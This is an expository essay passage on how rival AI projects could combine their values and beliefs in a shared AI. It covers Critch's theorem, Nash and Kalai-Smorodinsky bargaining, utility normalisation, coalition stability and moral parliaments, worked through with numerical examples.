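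Critch illustrates the problem with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either cut it in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera and 10 percent sure it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has changed their mind.

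If the robot cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob expects the same by his own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

No robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights will carry out the bet. Critch proves this case by case, with *r* as Alice's weight and 1 − *r* as Bob's.

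- If *r* is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake, so Alice gets 0.
- If *r* is exactly 1/3, it is indifferent between giving Bob everything and cutting the cake in half. Even if it uses the colour to break the tie, Alice never gets more than 20.
- If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, and each gets 20.
- If *r* is 2/3 or more, the same results hold with Alice and Bob reversed.

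At least one of them always expects less than the 27 the bet offers. The colour is unrelated to how much anyone enjoys cake, so a robot with fixed weights has no reason to respond to it.

### Critch's theorem

The general result concerns a machine that makes a series of observations and takes an action after each one. Its *policy* specifies what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. The parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, but may disagree about how the world works and what the machine will observe. The proof has three main steps.

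Critch begins by showing that a policy is on the Pareto frontier exactly when, for some pair of weights, it maximises

*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

where E₁ is an expectation according to the first party's beliefs and E₂ is an expectation according to the second's. The argument is the one about the ruler. At this stage the weights are constant, and the parties use them to compare whole policies before the machine has observed anything. In the cake example with equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the even split scores 20.

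The next step replaces the two parties with a single imaginary world. Before the machine starts, someone tosses a hidden coin that comes up "1" with probability *w*₁ and "2" with probability *w*₂. The world then works as the party with that number believes, and only that party's utility counts. The machine's expected utility in this imaginary world equals the weighted total above, so a policy that maximizes it is on the frontier for the real parties.

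Such a machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence of how it landed. If the first party thought an observation likely and the second thought it unlikely, the coin probably came up 1. Following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It does this after every observation and picks the action that maximises the newly weighted sum, still using each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party.

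The machine therefore acts as if the party that predicts better were also more likely to have the right values. Critch derives this from the requirement that the parties make every mutually attractive bet, rather than assuming it. If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

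Small differences in the parties' predictions can quickly produce large differences in their weights. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the machine makes ten observations in a row to which one party gave a probability of 60 percent and the other 40 percent. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5, so after ten the ratio is about 58 to 1, and the weights are about 98 and 2 percent. If the first party had started with only 10 percent, it would have about 86 percent after the same run. Runs like this are uncommon, but if the first party is right about the odds, about 50 observations will typically have the same effect, with 30 in its favour and 20 against.

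A powerful AI would make far more than 50 observations. The weights stop moving if both sides' models learn from experience and come to make the same predictions, but by then one side may have lost nearly all its weight. The observations that shift the weights may also have nothing to do with either side's values, as in the cake example, where the whole cake goes to whoever was right about a camera.

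*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on bargaining, describes the arrangement as a series of bets in which the stakes are the weights. If Alice and Bob wanted to bet on the colour, they could instead split the cake and bet money on the colour. Rivals negotiating over the long-term future may have nothing else of comparable value to stake, but they could still limit how much of their weight they risk.

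### Experiments with a shared agent

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a computer game in which a character crosses a grid of icy squares. The agent had two owners who wanted it to reach different goals. The owner of Goal 1 believed every move would take the agent to the intended square, while the owner of Goal 2 believed the ice was slippery and each move had a 20 percent chance of sending the agent to the wrong one.

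When the researchers made every move work, the agent set off towards Goal 2. Each successful move was slightly better evidence for the first owner's view than for the second's, and eight in a row multiplied the ratio of their weights by about six. At the ninth frame, the agent turned towards Goal 1. When the researchers made the ice slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The owner of Goal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. A party that is completely certain of something therefore risks losing all its weight if it is wrong.

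Desai and colleagues then examined how each owner would judge the deal as it went against them. At every position along the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in which the losing owner's beliefs were true and measured how often the agent reached that owner's goal. On the solid ice, the owner of Goal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned away, and then expected much less. On the slippery ice, the owner of Goal 1 would have lost hope after one step. The researchers point out that such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation.

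These experiments confirm that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts, but they are too small to show much more. In reviews published with the paper by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), two reviewers noted that the agent could see its whole situation, although the theory is mainly about agents that can't. One of them added that the agent wasn't really learning, because it was given both owners' models in advance. Another reviewer called the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough to use it. This reviewer also expected people to prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favoured the other side.

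### Older impossibility results

Economists found the same problem before Critch. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have their own subjective probabilities. Pivato summarises the result as saying that if people's beliefs differ, a group that maximises expected utility with beliefs of its own cannot satisfy the ex-ante Pareto principle.

Dai found in 2008 that two AIs can both refuse to merge if the merged AI would average their beliefs. In his example, two AIs come upon an alien safe and can pay a dollar to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best alternative use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each would try its own and expect 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination only a 45 percent chance, so it would value an attempt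 at 1.35, less than the 2 it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere. It would leave the safe alone, so neither of the original AIs would agree to create it. Critch's machine could still try both combinations, because it would judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs.

Mongin drew a different lesson from the failure. When people differ in both beliefs and values, the differences can cancel out, so that everyone wants the same thing for incompatible reasons. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. The cake bet is a clear case, because Alice and Bob both like it only because each expects to win, and they can't both be right. Whatever the true chance of red, at least one of them would do better on average with half the cake, and both would if that chance is between one third and two thirds.

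According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024), economists have mostly responded by weakening the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs a weighted average of theirs. Under this rule, Alice and Bob's robot could cut the cake in half even though both would rather bet.

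One defect of an ordinary average of beliefs is that people who average their beliefs and then revise the result in light of new evidence generally get a different answer than if they revise first and average later. Franz Dietrich avoided this in 2021 with a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities together instead of adding them. Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving the rules for combining values and beliefs from one theorem, because how to combine values is an ethical question and how to combine beliefs is a question about evidence. Their weaker Pareto principle requires a weighted sum of utilities and leaves the group's beliefs open. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the debate to people who hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. Under one of its rules, the group may not discard any combination of its members' estimates.

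Critch made the opposite choice, keeping the full Pareto principle and giving up the separation between beliefs and values. This makes sense for rivals who are free to walk away, since each will use its own beliefs to decide whether to sign. But it also builds their overconfidence into the AI. If two overconfident projects both prefer a race to a deal, their agreement is also spurious unanimity. Under Critch's formula, they would in effect bet on whose forecasts are right instead of racing to build the AI. This would probably be safer, but one of them could still lose almost everything.

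### Can the parties avoid moving weights?

One reply is that the disagreement would disappear if the parties relied on a better forecaster. The *CEV* essay's author suggested, in answer to a comment, that a sufficiently capable AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than any person. The Pareto principle could then refer to what people would want if they knew what the AI knows. Everyone would in effect share the AI's beliefs, so a fixed weighted sum would again be the right formula.

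The parties could agree to this, but both would expect to get less than they could from a bet. Alice and Bob would each get half a cake, worth 20, when both could sign a bet they consider worth 27. They might accept the loss if they recognised that most of their confidence was unwarranted. They would also have to trust the AI's starting assumptions, and another commenter doubted that a probability can be objectively accurate outside special cases such as dice. Even fully rational negotiators can disagree if they started from different *priors*, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence.

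Exchanging information first would help more, because many disagreements would shrink once each party took account of what the other has seen. It would also prevent what Pivato and Tchouante call complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each is missing something different. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of three components, and a safety test will find it only in component 1 or 2. One lab has ruled out component 1 and the other component 2, so each gives the test a 50 percent chance of success. Even under the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues, the group would act on that estimate. If the labs compared notes, they would know that the fault is in component 3 and that the test will miss it.

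But rivals have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Critch suggests they could trade information. Alice might accept a smaller weight in return for what Bob has seen, because better information would make the machine more useful to her. A party might also misstate its beliefs to influence the weights. Critch suggests that each party could state what it would believe for every belief the other might hold, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs that are stable together. There may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear how to choose between them. Exchanging information also doesn't remove every disagreement. The theorem applies to parties that already know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to change their own.

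Dai later tentatively suggested another way out. An *updateless* agent chooses at the start the policy that is best by its original beliefs, then follows it without reconsidering after each observation. Dai suspected that merging such agents produces another updateless agent, and that Critch's argument therefore doesn't apply to them. Like Critch's paper, the suggestion leaves out uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

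Critch's own proof partly supports the suggestion. Its first step compares whole policies using constant weights, and an updateless machine could choose the best policy at that point and carry it out, without needing to revise the weights or have a single set of beliefs. But with the same starting weights, it would choose the same policy as Critch's machine. If the cake looked red, Bob would still get none of it. An updateless Bob would not want to reopen the deal, though, because he would still judge it by the odds he gave before the robot looked.

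## Who would get how much weight?

Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights, so the parties must choose them. Even equal weights, which seem natural for equal rivals, have no definite meaning until the parties agree on a *normalisation*, a rule for putting their utilities on a common scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so a party can multiply all its numbers by ten without changing its preferences. An AI that adds the two functions will then count that party's wishes ten times as heavily. In Tomasik's contest between ecologists and animal welfarists, equal weights gave the welfarists 50 out of 100. If the welfarists wrote down the same preferences on a scale from 0 to 1,000, equal weights would give them total victory.

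### Putting rival values on one scale

The simplest rule is *range normalisation*, which sets each party's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld needed a rule like this for his compromise among agents who can never communicate. He points out that adding the utility functions without weights doesn't avoid the need to choose weights, because choosing a function's scale has the same effect.

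Oesterheld rejected range normalisation because some agents would do better without a deal. If a beggar and a millionaire get equal weight, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and receives very little in return. Equal wealth doesn't fix this. Suppose a perfectionist cares overwhelmingly about one outcome that is hardly ever possible, while a pragmatist rates every outcome as simply good or bad. An ordinary decision might change the perfectionist's utility by 0.01 and the pragmatist's by 0.3, so the AI will side with the pragmatist almost every time.

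*Variance normalisation* rescales the parties' utilities so that each set has the same spread around its average. This helps the perfectionist, whose utilities lie close together in nearly every situation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reports a defence of the method by the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. They argue that if you know almost nothing about what the parties want, equal variance gives each party the same chance of changing which option wins, and so the same voting power.

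To calculate a variance, however, the parties need a list of possible outcomes, which they can draw up in different ways. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists list outcomes along their frontier in equal steps of the welfarists' utility. Equal variance then gives the welfarists about 52 and the ecologists about 73. If they instead use equal steps of the ecologists' utility, the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 62.5, even though the frontier and both groups' preferences are the same.

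Treutlein objects to settling a bargain by normalisation at all, because it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. In Treutlein's example, two players have utilities with the same variance, and both get 0 if they don't cooperate. The outcome with the highest total gives one player −1 and the other 3, so the first player has no reason to take part. This isn't quite a fair test, since no compromise of any kind could give that player more than 0. But the objection also holds in cases where both sides could gain, as the race between the ecologists and the welfarists will show.

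Oesterheld's own suggestion was to choose weights that give every participant the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing one agent's utility with another's, but if the agents get the comparison wrong, they divide the gains unevenly and everyone still gets something.

It also matters when the parties fix the scale. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each receive the controls of a distant cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and neither yet knows which flavour the machine makes. Suppose each can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other, and a cake is worth 2 units of utility to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other agent.

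If the agents agree today to add their utilities without rescaling them, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour it turns out to be, and with even odds each agent expects 2.2. If they wait until they know the flavour and then rescale their utilities so that a cake counts the same whoever gets it, each will send its cakes to the other. From today's point of view, that deal is worth only 1.8, and having no deal is worth 1.5. The agents therefore do best to fix the scale before they know the flavour, although the one who prefers the other flavour will want to back out tomorrow.

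### A race at odds of 20 to 80

In an appendix, Tomasik repeats the example with uneven odds. The welfarists now have a 20 percent chance of winning and the ecologists have 80 percent, so without a deal their expected utilities are 20 and 80. The frontier is still *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' utility and *E* the ecologists'.

At any point on this curve, giving the welfarists one more point takes about *W*/50 points from the ecologists. An AI that maximises a weighted sum will keep conceding to the welfarists until that loss equals the ratio of the two weights. If the welfarists' weight is *w* and the ecologists' is 1 − *w*, the AI stops at

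*W* = 50*w*/(1 − *w*)

Suppose the parties set the weights equal to their chances of winning, 0.2 for the welfarists and 0.8 for the ecologists. The AI stops raising the welfarists' score when another point for them would take a quarter of a point from the ecologists, which happens at 12.5 points. The welfarists expect 20 from the race, so they refuse. Equal weights give the ecologists 75, and they refuse because they expect 80 from the race. Both sides will sign only if the welfarists' weight is between about 0.29 and 0.47.

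Chances of winning can fail as weights even when neither side faces long odds. On this frontier, both sides would accept these weights only if the welfarists' chance of winning were between 50 and about 61 percent. The parties to Alexander's value handshake therefore can't simply use the odds of victory as weights. They have to account for strength through the disagreement point.

The parties could end up with any deal that both would accept. As Tomasik notes, once one side has firmly demanded a share, the other can only take what is left, ask for less, or demand more and wreck the deal. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing one of the acceptable deals.

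The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950, is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here that product is (*W* − 20)(*E* − 80). If the welfarists get 30, the gains are 10 and 11 and the product is 110. If they get 40, the gains are 20 and 4 and the product falls to 80. The product is highest when the welfarists get 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. (Tomasik, using a table with steps of two points, puts the maximum at about 34 and 88.) The corresponding weights are 0.4 for the welfarists and 0.6 for the ecologists.

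A product may look like an odd thing to maximise, but it removes the problem of scale. If the welfarists multiply all their utilities by ten, every product also becomes ten times as large, and the same deal still comes first. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions together:

- it leaves no possible gain unused;
- it ignores the parties' choice of units;
- it treats parties in identical positions alike;
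- it gives the same answer if someone removes options that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

The solution also has some support as a prediction. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is some chance that the talks collapse. Treutlein explains that the deal they reach approaches Nash's as that chance shrinks towards zero.

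Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other side gained nothing. The welfarists could gain at most 24.7, from 20 to 44.7, and the ecologists at most 16. Each can get about 55 percent of its maximum gain, which puts the welfarists at 33.5 and the ecologists at 88.8.

This is almost the same as Nash's result, but the two rules respond differently to changes in the options. Suppose the welfarists cannot get more than 40 under any plan. Nash's solution stays the same, since neither side was going to choose the outcomes that this rules out. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the welfarists drop to 32.1 because the most they could hope for is now lower. Supporters of the rule consider this fairer. Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, partly because it has more backing from models of actual bargaining,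 and partly because agents thinking alone in distant places are more likely to hit on it. The second reason doesn't apply to rivals who can talk to each other, since they don't need to guess what the other will think of.

An *equal-gains* rule gives both sides the same number of extra points, in this example 10.6, so the welfarists get 30.6 and the ecologists 90.6. This rule does depend on the scale. If the welfarists used a scale from 0 to 1,000, a gain of 10 points would mean very little to them, and equal gains would leave them with only 21.5 on the original scale.

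| Rule | Welfarists' weight | Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Who would sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | none | 20 | 80 | |
| Weights equal to winning chances | 0.20 | 12.5 | 98.4 | ecologists only |
| Equal gains | 0.38 | 30.6 | 90.6 | both |
| Nash | 0.40 | 33.3 | 88.9 | both |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.40 | 33.5 | 88.8 | both |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 50 | 75 | welfarists only |

The three rules that both sides would accept give the welfarists results within 3 points of each other. The welfarists' chance of winning matters far more. If it rose from 20 to 50 percent, Nash's solution would give them about 61 points instead of 33. Rivals therefore have much more to gain from arguing about who would win, or from changing what happens without a deal, by racing harder or making threats, than from arguing about the formula.

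All three rules start by subtracting what each side would get by racing, which isn't always the right way to treat a fallback. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, distinguish a disagreement payoff, which the parties get by doing nothing, from an outside option, which a party must choose to take, such as another job. Some economists argue that an outside option should affect a deal only if the deal would otherwise give someone less than that option, because a party that does at least as well under the deal can't credibly threaten to leave it.

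Suppose the two movements could leave AI unbuilt for as long as they liked, that each considered this no better than losing, and that either could start the race at any time. The race would then be an outside option, and the parties would begin by maximising the product of their full utilities, *W* × *E*. That gives the welfarists about 58 and the ecologists 67, but the ecologists would race rather than accept 67. The solution therefore gives them the 80 they expect from racing and leaves the welfarists 44.7. This is much more than the 33.3 the welfarists got before, although their chance of winning is no higher. Most real projects, however, keep building during negotiations, so the race is their default outcome, and they should subtract each side's expected utility from racing before multiplying.

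### Power, equality, numbers and contribution

Tomasik supports weighting by power by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating a settlement that roughly reflects their chances of victory to fighting a war. The best argument for weighting by power is that the strongest project will otherwise refuse to join, and the agreement will bind only those who were unlikely to win.

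Parties still have to decide whose estimate of power to use and the date at which to measure it. Tomasik expects the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow, so he wouldn't accept a deal that reflects only its present strength. But waiting is a gamble, which he compares to Groupon turning down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010. By 2012, Groupon's market value was below that.

The side with more power does not necessarily have better values. Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. A compromise between his side and its opponents would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because his side has almost no power left. But weighting views by power would have favored slaveholders when they were strong.

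Even parties who accept power as the basis of a deal can mistakenly count it twice. Some versions of Nash's solution give each party's gain an exponent that reflects its bargaining strength. But the disagreement point of 20 and 80 already reflects the welfarists' and ecologists' chances of winning, 0.2 and 0.8. If they also used those chances as exponents, the welfarists would get 26.2 instead of 33.3.

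Harsanyi made a well-known argument for equal weights, which Oesterheld discusses. People who didn't know which party they would belong to would have no reason to favour any of them, so they would give everyone's utility the same weight. Real negotiators know which side they are on, but they may still like equal weights because the rule is simple and neither side has to admit to being weaker.

But equality can mean several things. Equal weights are unacceptable to the ecologists, while equal gains leave the welfarists at 30.6. If the aim is to make the final results as equal as possible, the welfarists should get 44.7 and the ecologists 80, which is the least the ecologists will accept. Vohra and Ray recommend a similar rule, which they call "pragmatic egalitarianism", in which the parties come as close to equal payoffs as they can without causing anyone to leave. Their argument applies when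 parties can transfer payoffs to each other without loss, as they can with money. The ecologists and welfarists can't do this, because when one side gives up a point, the other may gain more or less than a point.

When every party gets equal treatment, it also matters who counts as a party. Suppose the welfarists split into two organisations with identical aims, and both sign the agreement. Nash's product now includes the welfarists' gain twice, so their result rises from 33.3 to 37.0. People who think numbers should count would welcome this, although it looks like a loophole.

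Treutlein argues for a version of this view. In one example, three people are dividing a gain of 1, and two of them share a goal that the third does not. Nash's solution gives two thirds of the gain to the shared goal, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives that goal only half. Treutlein considers the second result wrong, because the two people would each have received a third if all three goals had been different.

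Tomasik describes a more direct method, which he credits to Adrian Hutter. Each set of values is represented by an arrow that points toward what its supporters care about, with a length equal to the number of supporters, and the compromise is the sum of the arrows. Weights based on population are appealing when one project belongs to a state with hundreds of millions of citizens and another to a few shareholders, but they have to fall within the limits set by each side's power. If four fifths of humanity were welfarists, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the welfarists total victory, so the ecologists would prefer to race. At odds of 20 to 80, both sides would accept population weights only if welfarists made up between 29 and 47 percent of people.

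A party might instead claim a larger share because the others need what it brings. Oesterheld suggests making each group's gains proportional to the resources it puts in, since a group whose values are already well represented would otherwise have little reason to contribute more. He and Tomasik both mention the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average amount its joining adds to the total, across all the orders in which the parties could join.

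Suppose one company has the chips for a powerful AI and two others each have a suitable research team. The chips and either team are enough to build an AI worth 1. The chip owner completes the project unless it arrives first, so it adds the full value in two thirds of the possible orders and gets 2/3. A research team completes the project only if it arrives second, just after the chip owner, so each team gets 1/6. The teams have a weak claim because either can replace the other. Like pragmatic egalitarianism, this method works directly only if the parties can transfer payoffs without loss.

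A faction can also contribute by knowing how to make a deal better. In Tomasik's example, staples can have room for paperclips inside. The staple faction has half the paperclip faction's power, so a split based on power would give it a third of the resources. But it could offer to put paperclips in its staples in exchange for more than a third. The paperclip faction might accept, since it would get more paperclips overall.

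### When a smaller group can do better alone

With three or more parties, some could leave together and make their own agreement. Vohra and Ray give an example in which three parties can share a total of 1, any two can get 0.8 without the third, and a party on its own gets nothing. An equal division gives each a third, so any two would prefer to leave and take 0.4 each.

In economics, the *core* is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving the agreement. In this example the core is empty. Each pair would need a combined share of at least 0.8 to stay. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 2.4, which counts each party twice, so the parties would need at least 1.2 in total, but they have only 1 to divide.

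Vohra and Ray avoid this result by asking how a breakaway pair would divide its gains. Two identical parties would split 0.8 equally, so neither could credibly expect more than 0.4. If the full agreement gives two parties 0.4 and the third 0.2, every pair includes a party that already has 0.4 and has no reason to leave. The agreement therefore holds, although it treats three identical parties unequally. The theory doesn't determine which of them gets 0.2.

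The same authors describe a research race between three identical firms for a prize worth 1. Firms that work together become more productive. If this effect is strong enough, two firms that join forces against the third can expect more than two thirds of the prize, even after paying for their research. Each would then get more than it could under an equal agreement among all three, which could offer each firm at most a third. An agreement among all three can survive only if it gives two of the firms enough to make them stay, which leaves less for the third. Three equally strong AI projects could face the same problem, so equal strength might not lead to equal weights.

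In some cases the full agreement fails. Vohra and Ray also consider three countries that can reduce pollution at their own expense for the benefit of all three. If the countries are identical, the model gives these payoffs:

| Arrangement | Payoff to each cooperating country | Payoff to each country acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 | |
| Two cooperate | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| None cooperate | | 2.67 |

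Each country would most like to stay out while the other two cooperate. The other two would keep cooperating, because that gives them 2.89 rather than 2.67. A full agreement would have to give every country at least 3.50 to stop it from leaving, and the total available is slightly too small for that.

For an AI project, the danger of staying out depends on what the others do together. If they build an AI that is likely to win the race, the outsider could lose everything, as in the research model. If they mainly slow down to reduce the risk of a disaster, the outsider benefits from their caution without slowing down itself, as in the pollution model. An agreement that does both would give a third project reasons both to join and to stay out.

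Ignoring subgroups can also produce a deal that rewards the wrong party. Treutlein describes three parties who would each get 3 without a deal. Two of them could cooperate and get 5 each, while the third has little to offer the others but could benefit a lot from their help. Nash's solution for all three gives the productive pair 4.33 each and the third party 5.67, so the pair would do better to leave. Vohra and Ray instead maximise Nash's product only among agreements that no subgroup has a credible reason to abandon. They subtract each individual's disagreement payoff, but they don't subtract what a subgroup could get on its own, which matters only if the subgroup would otherwise leave.

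### People with no AI of their own

An agreement between rivals can also hurt someone who benefited from their rivalry. In another of Treutlein's examples, two parties get 5 each when they pursue their separate aims, and a third gets 15 because it happens to like what both do. If the two cooperate, they get 8 each but the third gets only 5. No agreement could give the two parties 8 each and the third 15. Customers, workers and small countries could be in the third party's position if they now benefit from competition between AI developers.

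The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has compared the danger that several AIs might make a deal at humanity's expense to European colonialism. European states were often at war with each other, yet they shared out large parts of other continents among themselves. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American prophet who hopes, badly mistakenly, that his people can become a recognised nation, sign treaties and be protected by the European balance of power. A few human builders of AI could also make a deal at the expense of everyone else.

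None of the bargaining rules guarantees the public a share. The Shapley value gives nothing to a party that never increases the total by joining. Nash's solution would give the public a share if it were one of the parties, but the builders can reach an agreement without including it. If they can get everything without the public's help, whatever the public receives comes out of their own shares.

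The wild animals in Tomasik's example also have no power and cannot take part when the ecologists and the welfarists negotiate over what will happen to them. Their suffering affects the deal only because the welfarists care about it. Similarly, people outside the AI projects could get some weight if the builders care about them. Tomasik notes that a party's own utility function can value every individual equally, even though the deal between parties depends on power.

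Outsiders might also have something the builders need, such as labour, electricity, permits or votes. One person's contribution would usually be too small to matter, and negotiating with everyone separately would be impractical. Tomasik suggests that individuals who want only a modest future for themselves could form groups to bargain on their behalf, much as people join a group insurance plan. He expects that more powerful members could still get better terms.

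Builders could give the public a share and lose little themselves. Suppose two builders would otherwise divide all resources equally, and each party's utility grows with the square root of its resources, reaching 100 for a party that owns everything. If the builders give 1 percent of resources to the public, treated as a single party, each builder's utility falls from 70.7 to 70.4, while the public's rises from 0 to 10. An AI maximising a weighted sum of the three utilities would choose this division if the public had about 7 percent of the total weight. The builders might accept that out of generosity, or because they still need the public's cooperation. Once they can build and run the AI without anyone else's help, generosity is the only one of these reasons left.

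## Would a moral parliament work better than fixed weights?

Nick Bostrom came up with the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. They meant it for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent confidence, or *credence*, in a theory that counts only human welfare and 30 percent in one that also counts animals such as pigs. She has 10 percent in a theory that counts all animals, even clams, and 20 percent in one that forbids eating pork. If she follows the theory she thinks most likely, she orders pork pie, although she is 60 percent sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible.

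In a parliament of 100, the four theories get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but nobody objects much to the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry. Kira doesn't have to compare the wrongness of eating pork under one theory with the suffering of clams under another.

### When the delegates represent rivals

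Kira can allot seats based on her own beliefs, but rival AI projects, whose seats reflect power, have to argue about who is stronger or find some other way to agree on how to divide them.

In another respect, rival AI projects have an easier task than moral theories, because if they fail to agree, they race. That outcome can serve as the disagreement point that the Nash bargaining solution requires. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the delegates' talks with this solution but found no obvious disagreement point, because moral theories bargain only metaphorically and nothing in particular happens if they fail to agree.

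Seats also stop a party from gaining influence by splitting. Under Nash's solution for equal parties, the welfarists could gain by splitting into two organisations. In a parliament, a 20-seat party that splits in half becomes two ten-seat parties with the same total votes.

### Why votes count as chances

Under majority rule, a party with 51 of 100 seats can ignore the other 49. In Bostrom's 2009 post, the delegates therefore act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord adopt the same rule and call it *proportional chances voting*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.

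Amar (1984) had already proposed a similar rule for electing legislatures. Officials would draw one ballot at random, so a candidate with 60 percent of the vote would have a 60 percent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord add bargaining before the draw, so the chosen ballot may name a compromise.

In both versions of the parliament, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes always wins, so an option with hardly any support never gets chosen by bad luck. Kira can imagine that her delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would find out, and so would rival projects. Rivals would therefore have to hold a real lottery, because the larger party would stop making concessions once it knew that its votes would always prevail. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig,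 Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes the same problem in groups that seek consensus but fall back on majority rule, where the majority can just wait for the deadline.

### A parliament with 60 seats and 40

Suppose project A has 60 seats, project B has 40, and they must settle two issues. Winning issue 1 is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. Winning issue 2 is worth 3 to A and 9 to B. Losing an issue is worth 0.

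| Procedure | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 12 | 0 |
| Proportional chances without a deal | 7.2 | 4 |
| A takes issue 1 and B takes issue 2 | 9 | 9 |

Under majority rule, A wins both issues and has no reason to trade. Under proportional chances voting, A expects 60 percent of 12 and B expects 40 percent of 10. Both do better if A's delegates vote with B on issue 2 and B's delegates vote with A on issue 1.

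The parties can find this trade without comparing A's units with B's. If B multiplied all its numbers by 20, it would expect 80 from the lottery and 180 from the trade, so it would still trade. An AI with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would also choose the trade if it used the original numbers. But after B's change of scale, it would give B both issues, because B's interest in issue 1 would count for 0.4 × 20 = 8 and A's for 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a normalisation, which they don't need in a parliament.

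The lottery also suits rivals because it can give each side the same odds as the race without the damage. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a race for everything, the race is worth 7.2 to A and 4 to B, which is also what they expect from the parliament if their talks fail. Either side can secure that much by voting for its own favourites, whatever the other does. The parties can therefore set seats equal to the odds of victory without making anyone prefer the race. Fixed weights set that way gave the welfarists less than they expected from the race, but with 20 of 100 seats they could expect at least as much.

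Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum would reject in favour of something more extreme, but this is less convincing. Suppose A and B have 50 seats each, each side's own plan is worth 10 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 4 to each. The lottery gives each plan an even chance, so it is worth 5 to each side, and delegates who maximise expected utility would turn the compromise down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed something similar in Nash's solution. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals can split the money or toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it, and under their assumptions the solution ranks the two options equally. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

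### Keeping the delegates to their promises

The trade between A and B works only if both vote as promised. The table shows what each expects if one or both secretly vote for their own favourites.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A 9, B 9 | A 5.4, B 9.4 |
| A breaks it | A 10.8, B 3.6 | A 7.2, B 4 |

Each side gains by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so without enforcement they end up with 7.2 and 4 again. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

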